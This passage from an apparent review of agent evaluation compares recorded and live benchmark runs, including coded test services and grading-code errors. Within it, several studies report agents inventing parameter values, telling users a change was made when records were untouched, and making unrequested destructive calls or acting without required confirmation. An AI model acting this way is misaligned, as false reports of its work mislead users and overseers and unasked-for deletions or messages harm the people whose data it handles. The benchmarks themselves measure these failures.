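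Alkhouli and colleagues also concede the main point, so the disagreement is over which source of error is worse. The recorded history has an advantage for finding out which kinds of call a model gets wrong, since every model faces the same situation, but it is a poor basis for claims about completed conversations. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that makes a flawless call from a recorded dialogue in which the user has already been asked for the parameter `appName`. In direct conversation with a person, the same assistant forgets to ask for that parameter and invents a value. The example does not measure how often this happens.

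### A precedent in question answering

Researchers met the same problem earlier in conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of questions about a passage. The usual tests supplied the correct answers to all earlier questions, whatever the system had said. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this method ranked four systems correctly.

Li, Gao and colleagues had people question the systems on 100 passages from QuAC, a standard dataset. The questioners asked 8 to 12 questions in each conversation, without seeing the passage. Afterwards they read the passage and judged the answers, and two other people checked those judgements. The study collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers. The researchers also ran the automatic test in two ways, with the reference answers in the history and with the system's own answers.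 F1 in the table below measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

| System | Reference history (F1) | Own history (F1) | Human judgement (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow beat BERT with the reference history but lost to it by five points with its own history, and the human judges also ranked GraphFlow last. ExCorD's lead of 2.3 points over HAM shrank to almost nothing in the human evaluation. The human scores are higher throughout, partly because people accept correct answers that differ from the reference and partly because they asked more open questions, which are easier. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the systems rank than of how much a reference history inflates their scores.

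GraphFlow fell largely because, with its own history, it recognised fewer of the questions that have no answer in the passage. It recognised 59% of them with the reference history but only 33% with its own, while no other system dropped by more than seven points. On answerable questions alone, the human judges put GraphFlow well ahead of BERT, at 83.2% to 75.9%. Scoring with the reference history still produces the wrong order on those questions, with GraphFlow narrowly first of the four systems when the judges placed it third. A correct history therefore helped GraphFlow much more than the other systems, and a test that always supplied one couldn't reveal this.

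The passage stays the same whatever a system answers, so these results show the effect of a changed conversation but not of changed data. The four systems were also small, specialised models, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for a current agent.

Putting the system's own answers into the history ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did, but the recorded questions were follow-ups to answers that the system might not have given. In one conversation, the first question is about the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, and the reference answer is "Punch in the Face". The system replies that it cannot answer, so "it" in the next recorded question, "How did it fare?", refers to nothing. Li, Gao and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best system, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid in this or a similar way.

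They then used a program to detect questions with a lost reference and restore the missing name. This kept the order of the four systems and agreed better with people for most pairs. But when they asked which of two systems did better on a given passage, every automatic method, including this one, agreed with the human judges less than 70% of the time.

This difficulty would also arise if CONFETTI let a model keep its own calls and replies while the user's messages stayed fixed. Suppose the agent in Maya's recorded conversation asks whether she wants the morning or evening flight, and she answers, "The evening one." A model that instead asked which card to charge would get the same reply.

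## Experiments that compare recorded runs with live ones

Li, Gao and colleagues tested question-answering systems in both recorded and live conversations, but the passage the questions were about stayed the same whatever a system answered. Agents can change the data they work on, so they need separate experiments. One kind splits a live run at a chosen step, lets a different model finish it, and measures how much of the original recording still applies. Another gives the same agents both a recorded test and a live one.

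Recorded and live scores can agree in ranking (they put the agents in the same order) or in level (they give similar percentages). A developer choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but an airline deciding whether an agent can change bookings unsupervised needs the level to estimate how many bookings the agent would get wrong.

### Splitting a live run

Gonuguntla studied routers, which are programs that choose the language model for each request, usually to save money by sending easy work to a small model. A router is cheap to test on single questions because the evaluator can collect every model's answer to every question once, then look up the answers that the router would have chosen. But some routers now switch models in the middle of an agent's run. Evaluators who use the lookup for these routers assume that the rest of the recorded run would have been the same despite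 the switch.

Gonuguntla tested this assumption on software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent gets a code repository and a bug description and works by issuing shell commands. One of two models, Qwen3-4B or the larger Qwen3-14B, first worked on each task alone for up to 50 steps. Gonuguntla then picked the points 30% and 70% of the way through that run, started a fresh copy of the repository for each, and reran the recorded commands up to that point. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same exit code, so errors in rebuilding the repository can't explain much of what followed. The other model then received the recorded conversation so far and worked live to the end.

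Each fork also had a control, in which the original model continued from the same rebuilt point. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, so the effect of a swap is how much more it changes the run than the control does.

Gonuguntla used two measures to compare the commands after the fork with those in the original run. Edit distance here is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Replay validity is the share of the original's remaining commands that come before the first difference. Suppose that after the fork the original agent opened a file, edited it, ran the tests and submitted, and the new model did the same but searched for a function after opening the file. The edit distance is 0.2 (one insertion in a list of five), and replay validity is 25% (one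 command of four).

Replay validity is therefore a strict measure. The extra search in this example changes no files, so the recorded test results would still be correct. But every step after the search counts as invalid because the conversation no longer matches the recording.

### How soon the recordings stopped applying

The experiment covered 717 forks across six sets of 30 tasks, three sets for each direction of switching. The table gives averages.

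| Switch | Fork point | Edit distance after a swap | Edit distance in the control | Replay validity after a swap | Replay validity in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 39.4% | 85.8% |

Gonuguntla describes the swaps as rewriting 61–94% of the later commands. The controls rewrote 16–67% by the same measure, so the effect of the swap itself is the difference, 25–66 percentage points. The swaps rewrote a larger share of commands than their controls in all six sets of tasks and at both fork points.

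The runs usually diverged from the recordings immediately. After an early swap, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of upgrades and 77% of downgrades, compared with 35% and 6% of the matching controls. Only 3–8% of the replayed states stayed valid. Late swaps invalidated less of the recording, probably because the new model started from a repository where the first model had already done much of its work.

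### Noise from the model server

The controls diverged even though Gonuguntla set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next piece of text every time and should make its output repeatable. A server handles many requests together, and tiny differences in rounding can change which of two nearly equal options ranks first. An agent may then issue a different command, get a different result and continue from there.

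How often the controls diverged depended on the setup. To fit the models on one graphics card, Gonuguntla used quantized versions, which store a model's numbers at lower precision. Controls diverged in 90–96% of forks for the small model, which used the FP8 format, and in 50–53% for the large model, which used AWQ. Because each model ran in only one format, the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

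This serving noise limits how accurate any replay can be. At early forks with the small model, only 27% of the recorded steps stayed valid when the same model continued the run. The final code changes also varied between a model's original run and its own control, with an average text similarity of 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one on a scale from 0 to 1. A mismatch between a recording and a new agent's run is therefore weak evidence about the new agent unless the evaluator knows how well the old agent can reproduce its own recording.

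### Predicting success from old logs

Gonuguntla also tested whether replay could predict if switching to a second model would lead to a successful repair. Replay predicted success if the second model had fixed the same bug in a complete run on its own.

These predictions agreed with the live results in 97–100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. Replay was wrong in all five cases where a success was either predicted or observed. In three of them, the switch fixed a bug after replay had predicted failure, and in the other two, replay predicted success but the live run failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

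This is weak evidence about outcomes. Working alone, the models solved at most one task in each set of 30 (0–3%). In one set, the large model used up its 50 steps without submitting anything in 24 of 30 runs. The three real successes came from two tasks, and the two false predictions probably came from a single recorded run, since the method makes the same prediction for both fork points. When successes are this rare, even a moderately good method could easily miss all of them. Gonuguntla claims only the direction of the result and concedes that the study doesn't show that replay puts routers in the wrong order.

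The live runs give some sign that swaps affect outcomes. Five swaps, on three tasks, changed whether the agent fixed the bug, while none of the 359 controls did. But the evidence that replayed histories soon stop matching reality is much stronger, because it comes from hundreds of forks and doesn't depend on whether the agents succeed.

### From switching models to testing a new agent

In a benchmark such as CONFETTI, a new model makes one call after a recorded history, and the benchmark then returns to the recording. The nearest equivalent in Gonuguntla's study is the first command after a fork. When a model received another model's history after an early swap, this command differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time. A matcher would mark all of these different commands wrong. But the recorded runs had nearly always failed to fix the bug, so many of the new commands may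 have been as good or better.

The exact rate is unlikely to apply to other kinds of agent. A programmer can write the same action as many different shell commands, and Gonuguntla's comparison treats any difference in wording as a different action. There are fewer ways to write a call such as `change_flight`, which takes a booking number and a date, so agents that use structured function calls would probably match their recordings more often.

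The finding about replay validity applies better. A developer who feeds stored results to a new agent from the start of a task is in effect swapping models at step zero. Gonuguntla didn't test a fork at step zero, but early forks diverged more than late ones, so there is no reason to expect a better match at the start. The five failed predictions don't apply in the same way, because a turn-level benchmark doesn't involve predicting the outcome of a run that one model begins and another finishes. Researchers could also use the forked runs to check corrections such as importance sampling against real outcomes.

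### A tool-using agent with and without teacher forcing

In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) tested function-calling agents with both recorded and live runs. The TRACER program shortens the list of tools an agent sees. It stores the order of calls from past successful runs in a tree, finds the branch that matches the agent's calls so far, and offers the tools most likely to come next. The main tests used retail and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench, with synthetic tools added to bring the total to as many as 128 tools.

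One test uses teacher forcing. In the other, which Kher and colleagues call free-running, the model's own calls and reasoning stay in the history, and coded tools execute the calls. Each run covers one turn, the work between two user messages. It ends after 20 steps, or earlier if a grader finds the database in the correct state and the agent has made any required reads.

Under teacher forcing, GPT-5.4 chose the right tool more often with TRACER's shortlist than with the full list at all 12 combinations of tool collection and list length. When TRACER offered five of the 128 tools, the model chose the right one 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% when it saw them all. But in free-running, TRACER had a lower task success rate than the full list at 8 of the 12 combinations. On the largest collection, TRACER had to offer 30 tools to match the full list's success rate (58.3% against 58.2%).

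The reversal plausibly comes from how TRACER works. One wrong call can produce a sequence that isn't in the tree, and the program then has to fall back on comparing tool descriptions with the conversation. Teacher forcing makes this less common by returning the agent to the reference path. With GPT-5.4 and the largest collection, 12.7% of steps had an unfamiliar sequence under teacher forcing, compared with 36.7% in free-running. In the teacher-forced test, accuracy on such steps was about 43 points below the overall figure.

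For GPT-5.4-mini, teacher forcing understated TRACER's benefit. On the largest collection, TRACER's lead in teacher-forced tool selection was 4.0 points with five tools and 0.3 with 30, while its lead in free-running task success was 13.7 to 15.2 points across all list lengths. The teacher-forced gains were similar for the two models and did not accurately predict the free-running gains for either.

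Most of the free-running differences were small, with 16 of the 24 comparisons across both models falling within three points either way. The tool selection test compares each choice with one recorded order, while the task success test accepts any order that produces the right result, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring rather than from errors carrying forward.

### Web agents on stored and live pages

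Researchers have compared web agents on stored and live pages using Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. It contains saved pages and the actions that human annotators took on them. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) describes the usual offline test, which scores an agent turn by turn and counts a task as a success only if every step matches the annotator's action.

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) compared offline and live results on 90 tasks. They updated tasks that had gone out of date and replaced those that no longer worked. On the live sites, a person watched each run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had finished the task.

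They tested FLAN-T5-XL, a small model fine-tuned on Mind2Web recordings, and GPT-4, which had no such training. They also tested two versions of their own agent, SeeAct, in which GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes what to do next. In the first version, the model then picks the matching button or link from a list, while in the second a person finds it. The table shows how many of the 90 tasks each agent completed.

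| Agent | Stored pages, every step correct | Stored pages, one mistake allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| SeeAct | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| SeeAct with human help | 12 | 25 | 46 |

On stored pages with one mistake allowed, FLAN-T5-XL completed twice as many tasks as SeeAct without human help. On live websites, SeeAct completed 34 tasks and FLAN-T5-XL completed 8. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller reversal between FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4 rests on a difference of only four live tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which was recorded.

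The success rates themselves also differed between live and offline runs, and no single multiplier could convert the offline rates into live ones. FLAN-T5-XL's live success rate was about twice its strict offline rate, while SeeAct's was more than 11 times its own strict offline rate.

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal on 40 tasks. They tested MindAct, another model trained on Mind2Web, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On live sites, they scored agents by milestones that any successful route must include, such as reaching a particular page or applying a required filter.

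| Agent | Correct steps on stored pages | Milestones reached on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% |

MindAct ranked first on the recorded runs and last on the live ones. It completed three live tasks and the other two agents completed four each, which is too small a difference to show much. The milestone scores differ more clearly, but milestone scoring is more lenient than step matching, so the change in scoring may account for part of the reversal.

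In both studies, the model trained on the recordings lost its advantage on live sites. It had learned to imitate the same kind of human demonstrations that supplied the answer key, which helps in an offline test even when another route would work equally well. The result may matter less for current agents, which are far stronger, but it is still a reason for caution when a benchmark compares a model trained on its recordings with one that wasn't.

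Online-Mind2Web is a newer version of Mind2Web with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced it and found that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5, in an evaluation that cost $171. The Browser-Use agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.3% and cost about $1,600 to evaluate. These live success rates don't measure how well offline scores would have predicted them, but the cost of live evaluation helps explain why developers still want an offline test that predicts live results.

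### Keeping the model's own history

Semi-online evaluation is meant to make recorded tests more realistic without running a live service. It keeps the model's own steps in the history where they match the reference.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a strict form of this method for agents that operate phone apps. The test shows the agent the next recorded screen each time its action matches the recording, and ends the run at the first mismatch. The resulting progress score resembles HammerBench's progress rate, except that HammerBench takes its history from a fixed dialogue.

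Lu, Ye and colleagues compared this score with success on AndroidWorld, the interactive phone benchmark. They report an R² of 0.934. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a fitted line or curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was 0.470 for ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl, the source of the recordings, and 0.398 for another offline test, GUI Odyssey.

The advantage looks smaller across the paper's full results. Nine models and training variants, five of them versions of the same model, have scores on the semi-online test, AndroidControl and AndroidWorld. In straight-line fits to the live AndroidWorld scores, the semi-online score has an R² of about 0.71, compared with 0.50 for ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl. Semi-online evaluation is still the better predictor, but the results don't support treating it as a near-perfect substitute for a live test.

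Ordinary step accuracy can be a poor guide to live task success. AgentCPM-GUI-8B got 69.2% of steps right on AndroidControl, slightly more than UI-S1-7B's 68.2%, but completed only 16.4% of tasks on AndroidWorld, compared with 34.0% for UI-S1-7B. The ranking of two training methods also reversed. Reinforcement learning on recorded histories raised a base model's step accuracy from 52.7% to 59.0%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, it raised AndroidWorld success from 14.9% to only 15.7%, while fine-tuning raised it to 21.7%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the use of recorded histories may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

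Qu and colleagues use a gentler version, which puts the recorded step into the history after a mismatch and continues.

Suppose an agent has to search for hotels in London. It taps the search box, as the recorded user did, and notes that it will type the city next. Both the tap and the note stay in its history. If it then opens a menu instead of typing, the test marks that step wrong and replaces it in the history with typing "London". The agent can use its own earlier reasoning, but it never has to find its way out of the menu.

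This change raised the average step score by up to 3.7 points among the eight models in the main comparison. In a separate test with GUI-Owl-7B, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers replaced more of the reference history with the model's own correct steps. Replacing recent steps helped more than replacing early ones. A history that a model didn't produce can therefore make it look slightly worse than it is, even when every action in that history is correct.

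Qu and colleagues then compared both scores with AndroidWorld results for six models.

| Model | Ordinary step accuracy | Semi-online step accuracy | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
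| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |

Semi-online evaluation raised the R² from 0.48 to 0.62 and the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.77. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no tendency to agree. The rank correlation improved only because semi-online evaluation corrected the order of one pair, placing Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking above Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The order of the top three models means little, because their AndroidWorld scores differ by only about one task in 116.

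Absolute semi-online scores still matched live results poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had semi-online scores less than two points apart, but one completed 13% of the interactive tasks and the other 52%. Qu and colleagues present their method as an approximation for judging individual steps, not a replacement for live evaluation.

### An offline test that largely preserved the ranking

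Offline tests can sometimes rank models in a similar order to interactive tests. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) built *AgentVQA*, a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos from settings such as web browsing, robotics and games. They compared its results with those from SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark in which models act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between scores on AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions and scores on SpatialWorld's physical tasks was 0.895.

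The correlation is strong and is based on 12 models, twice as many as in the phone comparison by Qu and colleagues. The sample is still small, and the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.97. The result also applies to only one closely matched pair of skills. Scores on AgentVQA's other subjects correlated less strongly with SpatialWorld scores, which suggests that an offline test has to draw on the same abilities as a live one to predict its results.

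AgentVQA also avoids one of the main problems with recorded trajectories, because Gupta and colleagues removed or rewrote questions that had more than one reasonable answer. In one rejected example, the goal was to delete a Lyft account from a phone. The answer key listed tapping the Lyft icon, but opening the full list of apps would also have led there. Only about 22% of the original candidates remained after the complete selection process. It is hard to guarantee a single reasonable answer in a recorded conversation, because an agent can choose any call at each step and several may work.

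Unlike in the interactive tasks, a model answers each question separately, and its choice has no effect on the next. AgentVQA therefore doesn't test whether an agent can recover from a mistake or cope with its own earlier actions. The high correlation suggests that, for these models and tasks, differences in scene understanding affected the ranking more than differences in recovery. Gupta and colleagues' analysis of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers fits this explanation, since 62% of its spatial planning errors came from failing to work out how a scene looks from another viewpoint.

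A rank correlation can be high even when the percentages are very different. The best model answered 62.5% of the spatial-planning questions correctly, but that does not mean it has a 62.5% chance of completing a task in a simulator. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and an interactive task may require many correct decisions in a row. A developer could reasonably use the ranking to choose which models to test live, but would need the live test to find out how often they succeed.

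## Benchmarks that execute calls in coded test services

A coded test service lets an agent work from the results of its own calls without affecting a real business. It also keeps records, so a grading program can judge the agent by what its calls did instead of how closely they resemble a reference.

Suppose Maya Lindgren has two flight reservations for Tuesday, one for herself and one for her daughter, and wants to move only her own to Thursday. Three agents try this in separate copies of a test airline service. The first moves the daughter's reservation by mistake. Its call uses a real function, an existing reservation and an available date, so the service carries it out. The second correctly moves Maya's reservation but then moves the daughter's too. The third moves the daughter's reservation, notices the error, moves it back and then moves Maya's.

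| Agent | Every call well formed | Reference call present | Same calls as the reference | Final records correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the final records distinguish the second agent from the third.

### The Berkeley leaderboard's syntax-tree check

Patil and colleagues built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard to address the difficulty of deciding automatically whether a call is valid and of collecting enough varied, realistic functions. Their first solution was the syntax-tree check, a form of call matching. *APIGen* (2024), which used the leaderboard to test its own models, reports that the grader checks data types as well as names and parameters. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the grader is strict about types but tolerates differences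 in formatting. A number sent as text can therefore fail.

The developers' main argument for the check is that it scales. In *BFCL Audio*, a post about a spoken version of the leaderboard, Salesforce and its Berkeley partners still call the method the gold standard for zero-shot use, where the model gets no worked examples.

Scale alone doesn't show that the syntax-tree check agrees with execution, and the abstract by Patil and colleagues gives no correlation between the two. Early versions of the leaderboard also ran some calls, which allows a rough comparison. In *Granite Code Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Granite model beat CodeLlama-7B by 22% on the syntax-tree score and by 14% on the execution score. Both scores favoured the Granite model, though by different margins, and the comparison covers only one pair of old models.

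### The leaderboard's simulated services

The leaderboard's third version added conversations with several user turns, according to its package page. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines the code that grades these conversations. That code runs the model's calls in eight simulated services, which cover files, support tickets, private messages, social media posts, share trading, trips, car controls and arithmetic. Each of the 200 conversations has four variants: a basic version, one that withholds a function the model needs, one that withholds a parameter it needs, and one with a much longer context.

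After each user message, the model can make calls until it replies without one. The grader runs those calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if the two copies have the same public state and every result of the reference calls appears among the model's results so far. The second condition catches a model that never looked up something the user asked for, since lookups don't change the state. It can also fail a model that reaches the right state without one of the reference lookups.

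This is closer to a live run than ToolTalk, which puts the recorded calls back into the history after every turn. But the user's messages are still a fixed script. If a model responds with "Shall I delete the file?" instead of deleting it, it gets no answer, and the turn fails because the reference solution deletes the file in that turn. The grader also doesn't check private state, such as the file system's current folder, so moving to the wrong folder is penalized only if a later call exposes the mistake.

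### Milestones and goal states

In TOOLSANDBOX, Lu and colleagues grade events along the way as well as the outcome. They argue that an agent may complete a task with different tools, in a different order or by trial and error, so they list only the events that any good run must contain, called milestones. In their example of an agent that has to send a text while the phone's cellular service is off, there are four:

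1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging function with the correct arguments, after both of these.
4. The messaging database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The grader gives each possible pairing of a turn and a milestone a similarity between 0 and 1. It then chooses the set of pairings with the highest average that respects the required order. Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no way to get it, so any call to the function that calculates time differences must use an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call. The final score is

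score = milestone score × 1 if no minefield matches, and 0 otherwise.

Some milestones still require a specific step. In the texting task, an agent that already had the right phone number and skipped the contact search would lose marks even if the message arrived.

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues score the agent only after the conversation ends. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state and the agent's messages contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much money two options would save. The agent can make any lookups, but the only change to the database must be that return, and its messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

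A single goal state works only if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity, for example about which card to use. They concede that an agent may break a rule and still earn full reward. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm violates the shop's policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

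### Failed runs that look complete

Microsoft's Thinkingbox, released in August 2026, applies state checks to a wider range of office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the records, and a simulated user supplies further details if the agent asks. At the end, the grader compares the whole database with the expected one, so a run fails if the agent misses a change, enters a wrong value or makes an extra change.

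Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the need for this with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, which the guest would discover at check-in.

Li, Ko and colleagues tested how many failures a weaker grader would miss. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 had failed the database check, and the team examined these for progressively stricter signs of completion.

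| Sign of completion | Share of failed runs that showed it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a closing message and no question | 84.9% |
| It had also made a call that changes data | 80.9% |
| Its last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

The 67.2% amounts to 53,697 failed runs. Even if all 41,827 successful runs had also met the strictest of these standards, 56% of the runs that met it would have been failures. The figure pools strong and weak models, so it doesn't apply to any one of them. The signs are also deliberately weak. A matcher with a reference call would have caught some of these failures, since 78% of failed runs left a wrong value in a record. But 43% of failed runs made an extra change, which a matcher that looks only for the expected calls can miss, as with Maya's second agent.

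In a separate analysis of 14 models, an average of 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from, which helps explain the clean endings. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. The analysis gives each run only one label and checks for these problems first, so it probably undercounts other causes, such as updates to the wrong record.

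Because the service can reset its records, Li, Ko and colleagues could also run every task 20 times with each of 18 models. Yao and colleagues had introduced a measure for such repeats, passᵏ, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. With 20 runs, the simplest version is the number of tasks that an agent completed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all 20 times |
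|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 of 507 | 128 of 507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 of 507 | 231 of 507 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 of 507 | 68 of 507 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it completed in every run. A company that lets an agent change customers' records unsupervised would care about this difference, which a single run of each task can't show.

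### Unnecessary, repeated and unconfirmed calls

A model can work carelessly and still reach the correct final state. On the Berkeley leaderboard, it can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, without losing marks. Kovalenko and Redchych's CAREFUL-Bench, published in November 2026, adds counts of such calls to the leaderboard's score.

To classify the 128 functions, Kovalenko and Redchych ran each one in the leaderboard's simulators and compared the state before and after. They identified 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes. Two people and two language models then labeled a write as destructive if its effect can't be undone or reaches someone else, as when a call deletes data, sends a message or moves money. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four labeled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

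Their program replays a model's logged calls and compares them with the reference. A conversation passes the stricter test if it passes the official one, contains no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and doesn't repeat a write when doing so would change the data again. The program counts unnecessary reads separately.

The new score barely changed the order of 11 open models (the rank correlation was 0.98), but it changed the gaps between them. Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% on the basic conversations because it made 48 unrequested destructive calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately through its API, made 17 and fell from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Unrequested calls were especially common when the benchmark withheld a function that the model needed, because models often used a destructive one instead. Unnecessary steps also cost money,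 because the model rereads the conversation at each step. They accounted for 2–28% of the text that the open models read in the basic conversations.

The rule against extra destructive calls can penalize an agent for repairing its own mistake. If an agent creates a file in the wrong folder and then deletes it, the deletion counts against the agent because it isn't in the reference. A live agent should make some repairs of this kind.

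Kovalenko and Redchych also replaced the silent user with one that gives scripted answers to questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, and most of the gain came from conversations where the user had answered. The models that rarely asked anything gained little or nothing. Almost all the useful questions were requests for clarification rather than permission. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed.

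Whether an agent should ask for confirmation before acting depends on the policy. The leaderboard's users have usually just requested the action, so a second confirmation may be unnecessary. An airline like the one in τ-bench requires confirmation, so a high score on the leaderboard is poor evidence that an agent would follow that airline's rules.

### Behaviour missing from the test service

A coded service contains only the behaviour its developers wrote. Yao and colleagues made their databases and functions as simple as they could, because simple ones are easier to keep consistent. At a real airline, Maya's third agent might have incurred two extra change fees or lost the daughter's original seat to another passenger. In the test airline, these outcomes could occur only if its developers had programmed fees and competing customers. A state check can't reveal such an omission, because the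 same code produces both the agent's final records and the goal state.

Coded test services can also fail calls that might succeed on a real device. In TOOLSANDBOX, if an agent turns on cellular service and sends a text in the same batch of calls, the text always fails, whereas a real phone might sometimes send it.

Requiring one correct outcome also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Li, Ko and colleagues excluded workflows with several defensible outcomes, which are common in customer service. In 477 of their 507 tasks, the grader does not check the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change and then misreports it to the customer still passes.

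Simulated users can make errors even when the tools are reliable. Li, Ko and colleagues automatically audited 19,390 replies from Thinkingbox's simulated user and found unsupported information in 6.3% of them. The rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. In TOOLSANDBOX, by contrast, the simulated user's error rate was nearly the same for every agent checked. If the differences in Thinkingbox are real, the simulated user may make the test harder for some agents than for others. But human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rates may be considerably lower.

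### Errors in the grading code

A grader often finds the goal state by resetting the database and running the reference calls through the same program that the agent used. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this replay had contaminated the public records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs τ-bench's airline tasks. The test airline adds every call it executes to a list, so grading added the reference calls to the agent's calls, and the leaderboard saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

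Liu compared the saved lists with the raw logs and found the grader's calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete reference sequence. The mix-up affects the records more than the original scores, but anyone who studies those records or trains a model on them would mistake the grader's calls for the agent's. It also makes later replays less reliable. Among records whose reference had at least two ordinary calls, rerunning the saved actions reproduced the original result in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's calls.

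A second error did affect the scores. τ-bench grades a conversation only after a formal ending, such as the simulated user's stop signal. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit before that signal came. As a result, the grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. For an agent program written for τ-bench, the grader ran on 98% of conversations.

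Liu replayed the general agent's own calls and graded the missing conversations. On the 41 tasks whose reference reads or changes the database, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap with the specialised program. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 28% to 33%, and every newly passing run contained the necessary write.

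Regrading old runs can create new errors too. In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, some calls use tools that belong to the customer. The regrading program checks the agent's name to decide how to rebuild the test environment. It didn't recognise the name in four files, so it left out the customer's tools. Each replayed customer call returned a message that the tool didn't exist, and the program issued a warning and continued without any changes that call had originally made. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, although the agents' recorded behaviour hadn't changed. A similar file with a recognised name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop.

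The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the errors Liu reported to them and added warnings to the site within five weeks, but left the archived records unchanged. As of November 3, 2026, the τ²-Bench developers had not adopted a proposed fix for the name check. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded, label each recorded action with the program that made it, and name the version of the grading code used for each score.

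## Live services that change, and caches of their responses

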